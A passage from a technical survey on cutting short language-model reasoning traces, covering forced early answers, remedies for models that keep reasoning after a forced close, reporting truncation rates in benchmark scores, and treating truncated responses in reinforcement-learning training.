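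| Cutoff | Accuracy, forced answer | Accuracy, Jev | Cost, forced answer | Cost, Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 65.5% | 73.9% | 22.2% | 19.1% |
| 1,500 | 71.7% | 75.8% | 38.3% | 34.5% |
| 4,000 | 75.0% | 76.5% | 57.7% | 53.2% |
| 16,000 | 76.8% | 77.0% | 88.3% | 84.1% |

Costs are percentages of the cost of full reasoning, which scored 76.9%. The gap between the two methods closes at higher cutoffs mainly because fewer responses reach the cutoff. In a closer comparison on 6,500 responses that had reached the 1,500-token cutoff, forced answers were right 56.4% of the time and Jev's answers were right 64.8% of the time. Giving both models the same last 1,000 tokens hardly changed the difference.

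Jev scored 68.0% with no trace, so much of its advantage comes from what it can answer unaided. Seeing the first tenth of a trace corrected 6.2% of its answers but turned another 3.7% from right to wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was much less useful in the same role, scoring 72.9% at the 1,500-token cutoff, about one point above forced answers.

The operator may not need the first model. On four subsets of the questions, Luna reasoning on its own at low effort cost less than every pairing of a reasoning model with Jev at 1,500 tokens, and it was at least as accurate in 18 of 28 comparisons. Cutting the trace short also lowered accuracy on the hardest questions. On GPQA-Diamond, Jev at 1,500 tokens was 6.3 points below full reasoning, and forced answers were 15.4 points below. A model that only picks from options can't supply a program or a numerical answer.

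### Why some models go on reasoning

A model forced to stop reasoning and answer can continue reasoning in its answer instead. Koh and colleagues saw this when models reached a token limit and when they were stopped early, but not when the models ended their reasoning themselves.

The text before the marker helps explain the difference. When a model ends its own trace, it has often just written its answer. At a forced close, the marker comes in the middle of the working, and the thousands of tokens of unfinished calculation before it make more calculation likely despite the marker. The continuation resembles the reasoning that the stop removed. It contains nearly all the uses of "Wait", and it tends to be longer when the stop cut off more of the trace (a correlation of 0.67).

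Koh and colleagues tested whether the closing marker gets too little attention by adding a constant *α* to its attention score. The model takes the exponentials of these scores and rescales them to get weights that add up to 1, so *α* = 4 multiplies the marker's weight by *e*⁴, about 55, before the rescaling. A marker that had 0.1% of the attention would end up with about 5%. In DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter distilled model, this cut the share of responses with a second closing marker from 16.3% to 3.8%. Boosting the trace's opening marker, or a token ten places before the closing marker, had no clear effect.

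Weak attention explains only part of this behavior. QwQ-32B wrote another closing marker in 60.3% of its responses even when it had skipped the trace, and boosting the marker helped it much less. Koh and colleagues think QwQ learned to repeat the marker during training.

Simpler remedies worked about as well in the distilled model. These are averages over five benchmarks, with DEER choosing where to stop:

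| Change at the forced close | Accuracy | Second marker | Tokens after the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% | 16.3% | 1,252 |
| More attention to the marker | 75.1% | 3.8% | 667 |
| Two markers in a row | 73.3% | 4.4% | 761 |
| A transition phrase before the marker | 74.6% | 0.1% | 444 |
| An answer template after the marker | 74.2% | 1.6% | 136 |
| Further markers forbidden | 69.4% | 0% | 2,189 |

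Forbidding further closing markers stops the repetition but makes the problem worse, because the model keeps reasoning and can't close the trace again. A transition phrase is the easiest fix, since it needs no access to the model's internals. The operator also needs a separate limit on the tokens after the close. Otherwise, a response with a cutoff of 8,000 tokens can still reach 12,000.

### Truncation in test scores

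If an evaluator marks truncated responses wrong, the score depends on both the model and the length limit. Readers can't separate the two effects unless the evaluator reports how many responses reached the limit.

Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, reproduced a study that had used a 512-token limit without reporting a truncation rate. Running the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on MATH-500 gave these rates:

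| Limit | 512 | 600 | 1,280 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses truncated | 45.0% | 36.0% | 3.2% | 0.4% |

This model has no reasoning training, and a reasoning model would usually need far more tokens. The median length was about 470 tokens at each of the three lowest limits, so an evaluator who looked only at the median would have noticed nothing.

In Cochran's main runs, which used the 600-token limit, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model got only 34.0% of GSM8K right. Cochran blames the limit and warns against treating the score as a property of the model. The warning is sound, but the 600-token limit can't be the main cause, because 86.7% of this model's GSM8K responses in a small pilot finished within 600 tokens. The graded answers came from short continuations limited to 150 tokens, and that limit seems a more likely cause for a model that writes at length.

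Even a generous token limit can cut off many more responses on one benchmark than on another. Althoubi allowed 32,768 tokens, and the four reasoning models in the study reached that limit on 0.3% to 0.6% of their MATH-500 responses and 7.9% to 11.4% of their AIME responses. Combining benchmarks can obscure this difference. Qwen3-8B with thinking on reached the limit on 1.2% of its responses over all five benchmarks, but on 9.2% of its AIME responses.

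On AIME, Qwen3-8B gave 520 right answers and 144 wrong ones in 720 responses, and the other 56 responses contained no answer. Its reported accuracy of 72.2% counts those 56 as wrong. If all of them had ended correctly with more room, accuracy would have been 80.0%. The limit stopped 66 responses, so at least ten of these already contained an answer that the software could extract. A reader therefore needs both the truncation rate and the answer rate, because neither can be calculated from the other.

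Truncation can also distort a comparison of one model before and after training. *GlyphBench* (2026), a testbed for training language models by reinforcement learning, reports results on a separate collection of reasoning problems, with responses limited to about 32,000 tokens. Training reduced the share of truncated responses from 22.55% to 6.54%. Finishing more often could account for up to 16 points of any gain in accuracy, even if the model's reasoning was no better.

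An evaluator can prevent most of this confusion by reporting a few numbers for each test:

- the limit in tokens, and whether it covers the trace, the answer, the prompt or all of them
- the share of responses that reached it
- the share that contained an answer the software could extract
- accuracy over all responses, with a note on how truncated ones were graded

For Qwen3-8B on AIME, that comes to one line: limit 32,768 tokens, 9.2% truncated, 92.2% answered, 72.2% right.

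Evaluations of models that have had further training should also check for reasoning traces, because some of these models stop producing them. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) sorts traces into valid, empty, missing and truncated, and reports accuracy separately for responses with valid traces. The truncated group includes any trace that starts but never closes properly, so it can include responses that didn't reach the cutoff. Accuracy measured only on responses with valid traces can mislead in the same way as accuracy measured only on finished responses.

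### Truncated responses in training

Reinforcement learning also limits response length. A truncated response usually contains no answer, so it gets the same reward as a wrong one. In GRPO, whenever another response in the group is right, the truncated response has a negative advantage, and the update makes every token in it less likely, including tokens from sound reasoning.

This puts pressure on the model to write less. *PAEC* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, used a limit of 3,072 tokens. About a tenth of the responses were truncated at first, and the share fell during training. The drop could mean that the model learned to reason more concisely or that it abandoned approaches that needed more tokens, and the truncation rate alone can't show which.

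DAPO, a variant of GRPO from 2025, dealt with this by overlong filtering, which leaves truncated responses out of the update. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the reasoning, which is that a penalty would punish correct tokens for coming before an arbitrary boundary. DAPO also has a gentler penalty that grows as a response of length *L* approaches the limit:

reward = *r* − *λ* × max(0, (*L* − *L*ₛ) / (*L*ₘ − *L*ₛ))

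Here *L*ₘ is the limit, *L*ₛ is the length below which there is no penalty, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. With *L*ₛ = 12,000, *L*ₘ = 16,000 and *λ* = 1, a response of 15,000 tokens receives a penalty of 0.75.

Filtering out truncated responses also has a drawback, because nothing discourages the model from writing responses that never end. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) trained coding models with different amounts of filtering. More filtering made responses grow faster towards the limit, and performance rose quickly, peaked and then declined. The most stable version filtered out a truncated response only if it contained no repeated sequences and had not been marked incorrect. Loops therefore still lowered the reward, and this version's final performance was higher than that of versions with full filtering or none.

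Some researchers use the limit to penalise long responses. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes the simplest reward of this kind, 1 for a correct response within a set length and 0 for anything else. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) used truncation as a penalty and cut output length by over 70%, with higher accuracy than earlier methods for shortening responses. It attributes the loss of accuracy under earlier penalties of this kind to poor optimisation, and it changes how training normalises rewards and chooses questions.

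A model can also learn to close its trace at a given point. The 14-billion-parameter version of Hermes 4, an open-weight model from Nous Research, reached its limit of 40,960 tokens on 60% of LiveCodeBench problems. In *Hermes 4 Technical Report*, Teknium, Jin and colleagues (2025) had the model generate traces, inserted the closing marker at 30,000 tokens, and trained it on these examples. Only the closing marker and the token that ends the response counted towards the training signal, so the model learned when to stop without learning to imitate its own reasoning.

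| Test | Score before | Score after | Over the limit before | Over the limit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 55.4 | 28.2% | 0.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 48.7 | 46.8 | 25.9% | 0.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 57.4 | 60.2 | 18.2% | 0.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.6 | 42.5 | 60.0% | 0.1% |

On AIME 2024, more than a quarter of the responses went from hitting the cutoff to finishing, but the score barely changed. Almost all of these new answers must have been wrong, unless the training also made the model fail some problems it used to get right. On LiveCodeBench, the 13.9-point gain suggests that nearly a quarter of the newly finished responses were right.

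The table omits the obvious alternative of skipping the training and inserting the marker at 30,000 tokens while the model is running. Teknium and colleagues note that the original model would already answer from an unfinished trace closed this way. Training is still useful when the people running a model can't control how it generates text.

Teaching a model to stop much earlier is riskier. During reinforcement learning, Han and colleagues cut each trace at several points, forced an answer at each point, and rewarded shorter correct responses more. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model then wrote 46.3% less on a set of olympiad problems, and its accuracy rose by 4.6%. *The Halt Vector* (2026) instead trained on traces from 150 problems, with everything after a chosen point in each trace deleted. One version shortened responses by 23.1% but lost 11 points of accuracy on held-out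 problems. Keeping the later tokens at a reduced weight led to a similar trade-off.
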